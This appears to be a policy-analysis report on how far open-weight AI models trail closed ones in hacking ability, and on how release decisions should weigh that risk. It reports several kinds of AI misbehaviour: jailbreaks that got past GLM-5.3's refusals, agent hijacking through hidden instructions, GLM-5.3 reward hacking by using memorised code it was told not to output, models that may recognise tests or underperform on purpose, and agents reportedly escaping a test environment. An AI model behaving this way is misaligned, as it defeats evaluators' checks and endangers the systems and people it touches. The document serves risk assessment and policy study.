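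Uncertainty in the score makes the lag uncertain too. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that a general lag of four months corresponded to eight points on its index, so closed models were gaining roughly two points a month. If a score could be off by two points, the lag could be off by about a month, and by more when closed models improved slowly.

The measured lag between closed and open models also depends on which dates are compared. A developer may offer a model as a service before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some closed models, such as Mythos Preview, are released only to selected organisations and never to the general public. To measure how long a capability stayed behind a company's safeguards, defenders should count from the closed model's first use anywhere to the publication of the open model's weights.

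### The UK institute's comparisons

AISI's July comparison covered GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used two kinds of test.

The 70 narrow tasks each required a specific skill, such as finding a flaw or working out how a finished program operates. They were divided into four levels: 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and 8 suited an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The expert-level result is based on only eight tasks. But when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the same two closed models were still the closest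 to GLM-5.2.

The longer tests took place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with flaws built in. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

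AISI's summary figure of four to seven months therefore combines measurements of two different abilities and isn't a margin of error. The longer lag may mean that open-weight models are weaker at sustained work than at single problems, but AISI can't be sure, because a model may stall either because it lacks the skill for a step or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also had fewer ranges than narrow tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed an even larger difference. It matched a closed model five months older on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

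AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in internal tests of models from most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warned in the July report that the narrower gap might not last, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps it had seen and no open-weight model had yet matched them.

By the autumn, an open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that both used the same agent and the same standard hacking tools, and that Mythos 5 ran without its safeguards. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, about four months before Moonshot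 launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and about five months before the weights came out.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training, which may have limited its performance, but it still matched the best closed models of June.

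### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI, which sells no models, found a longer lag in October. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) ranked GLM-5.3 highest among open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

This estimate differs from AISI's July figure partly because the two concern different models at different times. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before the jump in April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared in August, an open-weight model had to improve more to stay equally close. The estimate also depends on the date from which the months are counted. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, while counting back from mid-October gives March or April, when Mythos Preview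 came out.

The mix of tests matters at least as much. CAISI and Epoch AI disagree even on whether open-weight models lag more in hacking than in general ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be level in general ability with a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, and level in hacking with one from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Epoch AI's estimates show a longer lag in hacking. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, so long lags are not limited to dangerous skills.

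Another method compares models by how long the tasks they can solve would take a person. 4o4-ai's summary of the newsletter Import AI describes a study in which ten security professionals helped estimate how long 291 hacking tasks would take a person. The best models solved half of the tasks that took human experts 3.2 hours. By this measure, GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind.

Developers' training choices can change how far open models lag behind closed ones in a particular skill. One hypothesis, from The Decoder, is that Kimi K3 did relatively poorly at building exploits because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. But models can also learn in other ways. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model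 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A lag measured before such training is a poor guide to the next release's lag.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
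| 4o4-ai, length of hacking tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months to launch, 5 to weights |

The lower figures are safer for defenders to plan around, because an attacker needs only one open-weight model that is good at the kind of attack they plan to carry out.

### CAISI on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

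CAISI concluded in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though still well behind the best closed ones. One of its main tests, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running the attacker's code on the machine. The other test, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

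| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on one test and lost to it on the other. CAISI assumes that a single number can describe a model's hacking ability, so its combined score averages over these differences. A government worried about attacks on browsers would do better to look at the ExploitBench results than at the combined score.

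GLM-5.2's refusals depended on whether a request looked malicious. The model refused most of the 30 requests CAISI sent with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (text meant to get around refusals). But it worked through ten ExploitBench tasks, which resemble ordinary security research, without refusing, so an attacker who leaves out the malicious purpose does not need a jailbreak.

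CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document make a model act against its own user. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than the other open-weight models against attacks tailored to it, though not as long as the American closed models. This resistance protects users from outsiders but doesn't stop users from misusing the model themselves.

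The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report from the same month had given GLM-5.2 21.4%, so even one institute's figures for the same model can differ by a few points. Kimi K3's partial credit hides the fact that it never ran its own code through any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so with 20 on average.

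Closed models can differ in the same way. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* reports that Mythos Preview achieved full control through 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 through one. In CAISI's partial-credit scores, the two models were less than 17 points apart. Evaluators who test exploit-building should publish both the partial score and the number of complete exploits, since an attacker may have little use for an unfinished exploit.

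On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45% (95% confidence interval), but one success is enough to show that it can complete the attack. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

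### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026 and found that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a successful exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410.

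Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent of each other, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, to each side, so Mythos Preview could be about 6 points better than GLM-5.3 or about 3 points worse. The study therefore doesn't show which model is better at this task. It also doesn't establish that they are equal, because a true gap of 6 points would be large with success rates this low.

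The interval is probably wider than that, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent. The total of 410 is consistent with ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, in which case the six extra successes could all have come from one flaw. A model that can exploit a flaw once will often do it again, so ten attempts at one flaw are much weaker evidence about hacking in general than single attempts at ten different flaws.

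Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between attempts at the same task. With m attempts per task, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the interval widens by the square root of 5.5, to almost 11 points on each side. Comparing the two models flaw by flaw would recover some of the lost precision, since the same flaws are hard for both. The extra width applies only to claims about flaws outside the test. Repeated attempts improve the estimate for the tested flaws themselves.

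Fasano and colleagues also tried simple techniques for getting past the safeguards. These worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of tests, depending on the technique and the task, but never on the Claude models with their safeguards on. This doesn't prove that the safeguards are perfect, because a technique that fails in all of 100 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of about 3%.

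Anthropic has a commercial interest in both findings. It sells closed models, and customers can often use an open-weight model for much less. It also chose the techniques used to test its own safeguards. A result that makes open-weight models look dangerous and Claude look well protected should therefore have support from outside Anthropic.

Several results support the capability finding. CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although the two may have run the test differently. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch AI's Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These results don't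 put GLM-5.3 level with the newest closed models, since Z.ai itself reported 78.0% on ExploitBench for Mythos 5.

In its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI found, as Anthropic did, that safeguards did not prevent exploit development. But CAISI's results differed from Anthropic's in that GLM-5.2 was fairly resistant to public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. This may be because the newer model's safeguards are easier to get around, or because Anthropic used tasks that looked more like legitimate work. Resistance to jailbreaks hardly matters for someone who has the weights, because they can remove the refusals. It matters more to inference providers, whose customers can't change the weights and can only try to get around refusals by prompting.

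### Memory, cheating and recognising a test

A high score can also come from something other than the skill the evaluator wanted to measure. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them.

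When Irregular reviewed successful runs of these separate tests, it found that in roughly 80% the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version and see what changed. The score is therefore a poor guide to how well the model would find an unknown flaw, where it has no clean original to remember. These successes still have some value, because in some runs the memory supplied only an early clue, and in others it supported something the model had already found. Irregular had also seen closed models draw on remembered code, and cutting off the internet does not prevent this.

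These tests did not forbid the use of memory. In another set, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used that code to reach the right answer. Irregular considers this reward hacking, which means earning a good grade by a method the task was meant to rule out.

How much such cheating matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. It wouldn't bother a criminal, as long as the model can also break into real systems, but it should seriously concern a company that wants to give the model access to its own systems. In a comparison between models, cheating favours the model that ignores the rules most readily. Evaluators can limit the effect of cheating by using newly written or private code, reading the records of successful runs, and publishing scores with and without the runs that broke a rule.

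A related worry, which people have also raised about GLM-5.3, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which could bias the results in either direction. It might refuse more because it expects someone to check its answers, or help more readily because it takes the test network for a harmless simulation. It might also perform below its ability on a dangerous task. Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but finding none proves little. A better check is to run the same task in an obvious test version and a more realistic one, then compare the scores.

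### The same weights on different machines

When an evaluator tests an open-weight model through an inference provider, the provider can affect the score. It may compress the weights, cut off long answers, use different reasoning settings, or add a filter. At least one of these probably affected the results of Anzen Research's two tests of Kimi K3.

When testing GLM-5.2, CAISI avoided the problem by downloading the weights and running them on servers it controlled. It used a version that stores each parameter in eight bits instead of sixteen, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results, which made a serious error in the set-up unlikely. CAISI cautioned that the model might behave differently on Z.ai's service or another provider's, especially in tests of safeguards.

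Evaluators can't always run the same tests on every model. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when UK AISI and CAISI first published their assessment, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for the other models. According to Faisal, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service.

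It is probably best for evaluators to run the full set of tests on their own machines and repeat a small part of it on several popular providers. The full run measures the weights, which anyone can download. The repeats show whether customers of a particular provider get a weaker model, or one with better safeguards. To make the comparison repeatable, evaluators should report exactly which version of the weights they tested, how much it was compressed, and the settings they used.

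### Biology and other risks

AISI warns that its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities, and there is much less evidence about biology. CAISI sent the models sensitive biological questions and found that GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. But the test measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish these as compliance and accuracy. Without a check for accuracy, a model that confidently invented a laboratory procedure could look more dangerous than one that gave a short, correct answer.

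The non-profit SaferAI tested models on both hacking and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. For biology, this is the closest thing to the hacking estimates, but it covers only one open-weight model, so it can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its rivals in more depth, but newer models have long since overtaken all the ones it covered.

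AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers several security-related areas, but it focuses on the most advanced models and includes open ones only where relevant. CAISI's programming and science tests measure some of the skills an AI system would need to speed up AI research, though CAISI does not present them as tests of that risk.

Models are easier to compare on hacking than on biology, partly because a computer can check whether an exploit works. In biology, experts have to grade long answers, and a fully realistic test would need a laboratory. Publishing the biology questions might also help someone do harm. Evaluators could keep the questions private and still publish each model's overall score, its margin of error and the score of human experts on the same questions. They would have to test every model without its trained refusals, and closed models without their filters too. Evaluators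 can remove an open-weight model's refusals themselves, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model this way.

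## When a test result should change a release decision

Suppose an evaluator finds that a modified open-weight model builds working exploits in 30% of attempts. The developer can't decide whether to publish the weights from that score alone, because the decision also depends on what attackers could do without the model. The risk that a release adds is called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. By January 2025, Bengio and colleagues saw broad agreement that openness should be judged this way. Their definition also allows marginal risk to be negative, since a release may lower a risk.

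### The argument from marginal risk

People who favor release usually argue that we should compare the harm a model could do with the harm already possible using existing tools. They say those tools allow much of the same harm, so many releases add little risk and developers can go ahead with them.

The first premise is hard to reject, because withholding a model that explains how to pick a lock protects nobody if a hundred websites explain it too. But the premise only helps with decisions about a single release. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting hospitals from hackers needs to know the total risk, which can be high even if each developer added little to it.

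The second premise is a factual claim whose truth varies by subject and over time. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found only weak evidence of marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. This does not show that the risk was low, and they asked for more studies because they expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that a release can add little risk beyond existing models without that being very reassuring. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one biology test, and that other open-weight models did about as well. By that comparison, the release added little. But the best models were also within five points of the estimated score of human experts, so the existing models were themselves a cause for concern.

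The conclusion also assumes that two models with equal scores are equally useful to an attacker. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block them. Attackers can also remove an open-weight model's safety training and fine-tune it for hacking. Saxe uses these points to argue for making closed models widely available, and also wants American companies to release more open weights. But if attackers avoid closed models, an open-weight model that only matches a closed one may add a good deal to what they can do.

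Saxe's stronger argument is that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe also argues that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so a better model gives them little. Zhang is less optimistic, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to guard against all of them. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts that leaned towards attackers gaining more, at least in the short term. Saxe's point about skilled attackers is plausible, but it leaves out less skilled ones, who have more to gain.

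A complete analysis has to cover more than the model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. Here they are applied to criminals who use an open-weight model to turn a published Firefox fix into an exploit for computers that don't have the fix yet:

1. Specify the threat: who the criminals are, what they want, and how they would use the exploit.
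2. Estimate the existing risk: how often people already build such exploits without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as automatic updates.
4. Show the marginal risk: how much cheaper, faster or more common the attacks become with the model.
5. Assess how hard it is to defend against that increase, for example by delivering fixes sooner.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

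A test score contributes only to the fourth step. It shows that the model can build the exploit, but not how many more people would lose their files.

### Choosing the baseline

The result can depend on the baseline, which is whatever the evaluator compares the new model with. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests of exploit-building, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points above the open-weight Kimi K3 and 24 points below the closed Claude Mythos 5. It added a lot compared with Kimi K3 but seemed to add nothing compared with Mythos 5. Almost any capable model adds a lot compared with web search, which can't run an attack.

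The most sensible baseline is the best alternative the adversary could use. For a novice who wants to make a pathogen, that might be web search or a closed model with its safeguards on. For a criminal who wants to avoid monitoring, it is probably a modified version of the best existing open-weight model. A closed model that only registered organisations can use is a poor baseline for either, unless they could pass the checks or steal access.

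Evaluators should also put as much effort into the baseline as into the new model, which OpenAI didn't do with gpt-oss. They should compare costs as well as scores. Few evaluators do both systematically. Zhang points out that results are hard to interpret without a shared baseline, which evaluators often struggle to establish. Two developers who choose different baselines could both report a low marginal risk even though they measured different things.

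### Small increases that add up

A rule might let developers publish any model that scores at most five points above the best open-weight model on a dangerous task. Each release would then become the baseline for the next, so six releases could raise the best score by 30 points without breaking the rule.

Small gains on a test can also have a growing effect on an attack's chance of success. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

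| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Each release in this example raises the model's success rate on each step by five percentage points, but the first release raises the success rate of the whole attack by 9 points and the last raises it by 25. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent and a model can sometimes retry a failed one.

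One remedy is to keep a second baseline that doesn't move, such as the best open-weight model on a fixed date. This shows how much all the releases since that date have added together, while the moving baseline shows only what the latest one adds. It would be unfair to blame the latest developer for the entire series, and that developer would achieve little by withholding its model if a rival were going to publish an equally capable one a month later. But if every developer reasons this way, they will all publish, so the fixed baseline is most useful to whoever can set a limit for all of them.

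### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, proposed a process for making release decisions (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adapts an earlier framework that assumed the developer would keep control of its model. It applies only to open-weight models close to the frontier, so that smaller projects don't have to follow it.

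They consider four dimensions. The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what rules and oversight. The threat source is what might cause harm, including attackers, ordinary mistakes and faults in the model. The enabling capability is what the model can do, which for an open-weight model means what a well-resourced actor could make it do by fine-tuning it. Societal resilience is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because it has secure software or checks orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses the risk threshold when the first three together exceed society's resilience.

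None of the four dimensions has a unit or a scale, so they can't be compared in an inequality. Tse and colleagues ask instead for a "holistic judgment" of all four. Two careful reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. It is also unclear whose resilience counts. The framework refers to the society that receives the model, but people in every country can download the weights, including countries whose hospitals run old software.

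For capability, the framework calls for worst-case evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe the results as upper bounds, although such tests give only lower ones.

Under the framework, open-weight models should also have lower capability thresholds. If a company lets a closed model score up to 40% on a hacking test because monitoring and filters will stop some misuse, it should set a lower limit for an open-weight model, which can run without either. Lowering the threshold is right, but the framework doesn't specify by how much. The size of the reduction should also depend on whether the evaluator tested the released weights or a modified version. If the evaluator tested the released weights, the reduction should be large because others can modify them. If the evaluator tested a modified version, the score already reflects part of that danger, and applying the full reduction would count it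 twice.

Elsewhere the framework bases the amount of scrutiny on marginal risk. Models more capable than the best closed ones get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models at the same level get standardised tests, and models well below it get lighter checks. This fits poorly with the lower thresholds. Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by months, so the strictest level would rarely apply. A model could be far more dangerous than anything an attacker can currently download and still not be audited, because a closed model that the attacker can't use freely scores higher.

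The evaluation ends with one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, then watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosts take further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or runs the model as a service while it evaluates a release |
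| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release |

The yellow zone is difficult because the vetting and monitoring that make a yellow model tolerable don't work on anyone who has the weights. Before publishing the weights, the developer should be able to say what moved the model to green, such as a test that showed less danger than feared, or repairs to the software the model could attack. Waiting isn't enough unless someone uses the time for such tests or repairs.

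The framework's list of risks omits loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, and that they will add it if such evidence appears. They have a point, since closed systems can escape control too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes this summer's break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. But a developer can shut down agents on its own machines, whereas no one can shut down every downloaded copy of an open model. The framework treats this irreversibility as central to misuse, and it is just as relevant to loss of control.

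Z.ai also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells the kind of model the framework covers, and three of the framework's eight contributors work there. The proposals may still be sound, and their lower thresholds would bind Z.ai more tightly than the old framework. But the contributors present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, and write that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite Z.ai's statement of 14 August, which came two weeks before the weights were released and so couldn't confirm that Z.ai had followed its plan.

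### Which adversary the test represents

Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actors. Ordinary users run the model without modifying it and copy published methods for bypassing refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune the model on a single server. Professional teams can fully retrain it and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of the model's original developer.

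The tiers are connected because a professional team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. An evaluator who wants to know what ordinary users could do therefore has to test more than the released weights, since these users may soon have a version modified by someone much more skilled.

The four tiers describe how well someone can modify a model, not how much harm they can do with it. A trained virologist who has never fine-tuned a model would count as an ordinary user. Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, handles this better by separating six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The virologist would rate high on knowledge and low on technical skill, and an evaluator could test whether an uncensored model supplies what the virologist lacks.

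Zhang's main proposal is that evaluators should describe the adversary before running the tests, as medical researchers register a trial's analysis before seeing the data. Otherwise a developer with a worrying result could decide afterwards that only a government could have achieved it. With a profile on record, the developer can also commit in advance to what each result will mean for the release. It might decide to withhold the weights if a three-person team with $50,000 and six months could get the model through a complete attack. A failed attack would be weaker grounds for publishing them, since a test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

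### What developers do now

Most developers of open-weight models do much less than this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have mostly reused evaluations designed for closed models. It proposes four practices suited to the particular risks of open weights, which it calls proportional evaluation. Of the 37 families of open-weight models it reviewed, released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four, and most met none.

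These figures show how rarely developers follow the practices, but not whether following them would have stopped any release. They still weaken the argument that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available, since we don't know how dangerous those models are if nobody tested them properly.

A company can set a threshold without showing that its models stay below it. Zhang lists Meta among the companies that require closer scrutiny and stronger safeguards once a model passes set capability thresholds. That is more definite than the framework's overall judgement. But Özcan and colleagues found that when Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its safety framework at the time, and the framework didn't commit it to publishing one. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the models were below the thresholds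 or whether Meta had checked. OpenAI did better with gpt-oss, because it published both the level it was testing for and the result for a modified model.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reported that selected security partners would get access in controlled environments while the company tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Paying customers got access before the weights came out. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) carried a statement from a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

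Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, as scheduled. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company said the two-week wait was for an additional, comprehensive safety evaluation. Z.ai carried out the evaluation with partners it chose. The hacking scores it had published at launch explain its concern, but they don't show what the partners then tested or what result would have delayed the release further. The on-time release could mean that the evaluators found nothing serious, or that the schedule didn't depend on what they found.

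Z.ai had added three protections to the model: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who has the weights can get around all three. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model after release.

The main outside results came too late to affect the decision. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs after 32 days, and Pogorelec reported Irregular's tests after 63 days. Some of these organisations may have shared earlier findings with Z.ai. But a developer that wants outside evidence to inform its decision should give evaluators the weights before release and wait for their results, even if that takes longer than two weeks.

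A delay can still help defenders if they use it to find and fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai claimed at launch that its own models had found over 2,400, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write the fix and users have to install it.

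Two weeks gives defenders little time to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 143 days before the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar skill at building exploits, became available to download. Z.ai's delay accounts for 14 of those days, or about a tenth of the time defenders had. The extra days would have helped most with flaws that GLM-5.3 finds and earlier models miss, as long as the security partners were looking for them.

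Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, during the delay. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that its weights were already public. If the smaller model has much of the same hacking skill, the delay gave less protection than it seemed to. A staged release should cover every model in a family that might have the dangerous skill, not just the largest.

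The delay was therefore a modest improvement on publishing the weights immediately. It would have been more convincing if Z.ai had said beforehand which results would lead it to extend the delay, and had then published the evaluators' findings.

### What the lack of public attacks shows

Now that GLM-5.3 has been released, both sides of the debate can also check a prediction. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." OpenAI sells closed models, so it had a commercial reason to give this warning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 did not gain full control through any of the flaws in an exploit-building test. But that is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which is much better than Kimi K3 at building exploits.

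Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued on 6 October that the feared harm had not appeared. According to the summary of his argument in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), more than a month after the model's weights were released, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert also wrote that even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine," with more security incidents but no sudden collapse.

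How much this silence shows depends on how likely the public was to hear of an attack. Suppose that someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 helped with at least one serious attack by 6 October. Let d be the probability that, if it did, the public would have learned of the model's role by then. After hearing nothing, the person should lower their estimate to

(1 − d) / (2 − d).

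The estimate falls from 50% to about 17% if d is 80%, but only to about 47% if d is 10%. The absence of catastrophic misuse is therefore some evidence of safety, but very little when d is low. Özcan and colleagues went further in 2025, warning that it isn't evidence of safety.

For ordinary attacks, d was probably low. Only 39 days had passed, and an attacker who runs the model on a private machine leaves no record with a host. The victim sees the break-in but not the model that planned it. Investigators sometimes learn that a model was involved, but only through luck or an attacker's carelessness. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

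The lack of reports is much better evidence against the most alarming predictions. If GLM-5.3 had let criminals shut down power grids or banks in many countries, people would have noticed the damage before anyone identified the model. Lambert was answering claims of this kind, including a podcast host's remark in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands. Five weeks without such a disaster are evidence against the idea that one would follow quickly. They are weaker evidence against attacks that take months to prepare, or a steady rise in smaller ones.

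Lambert became less confident during October, as people disclosed a series of critical software flaws, including some in PHP and GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, works only if the victim visits a page the attacker has set up.

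The October disclosures suggest that AI is exposing flaws faster than before, which gives attackers more to exploit wherever defenders are slow to install the fixes. The disclosures don't show that GLM-5.3 caused harm. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits with OpenAI's and Google's models, and finding a flaw in order to report it is defensive work.

To get better evidence, investigators would need to record which model an attacker used, where they can tell, and hosts would need to report the misuse they find. Both would raise d, so a few months without reported misuse after the next release would be stronger evidence about how dangerous that release was.

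## Which models a repository should refuse to store

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people upload thousands of modified versions, and repositories have to decide which to distribute. A repository can't see how people use the copies they download, so it has to judge each model in advance from the files, the description and the uploader's account, and it rarely finds out whether it judged correctly.

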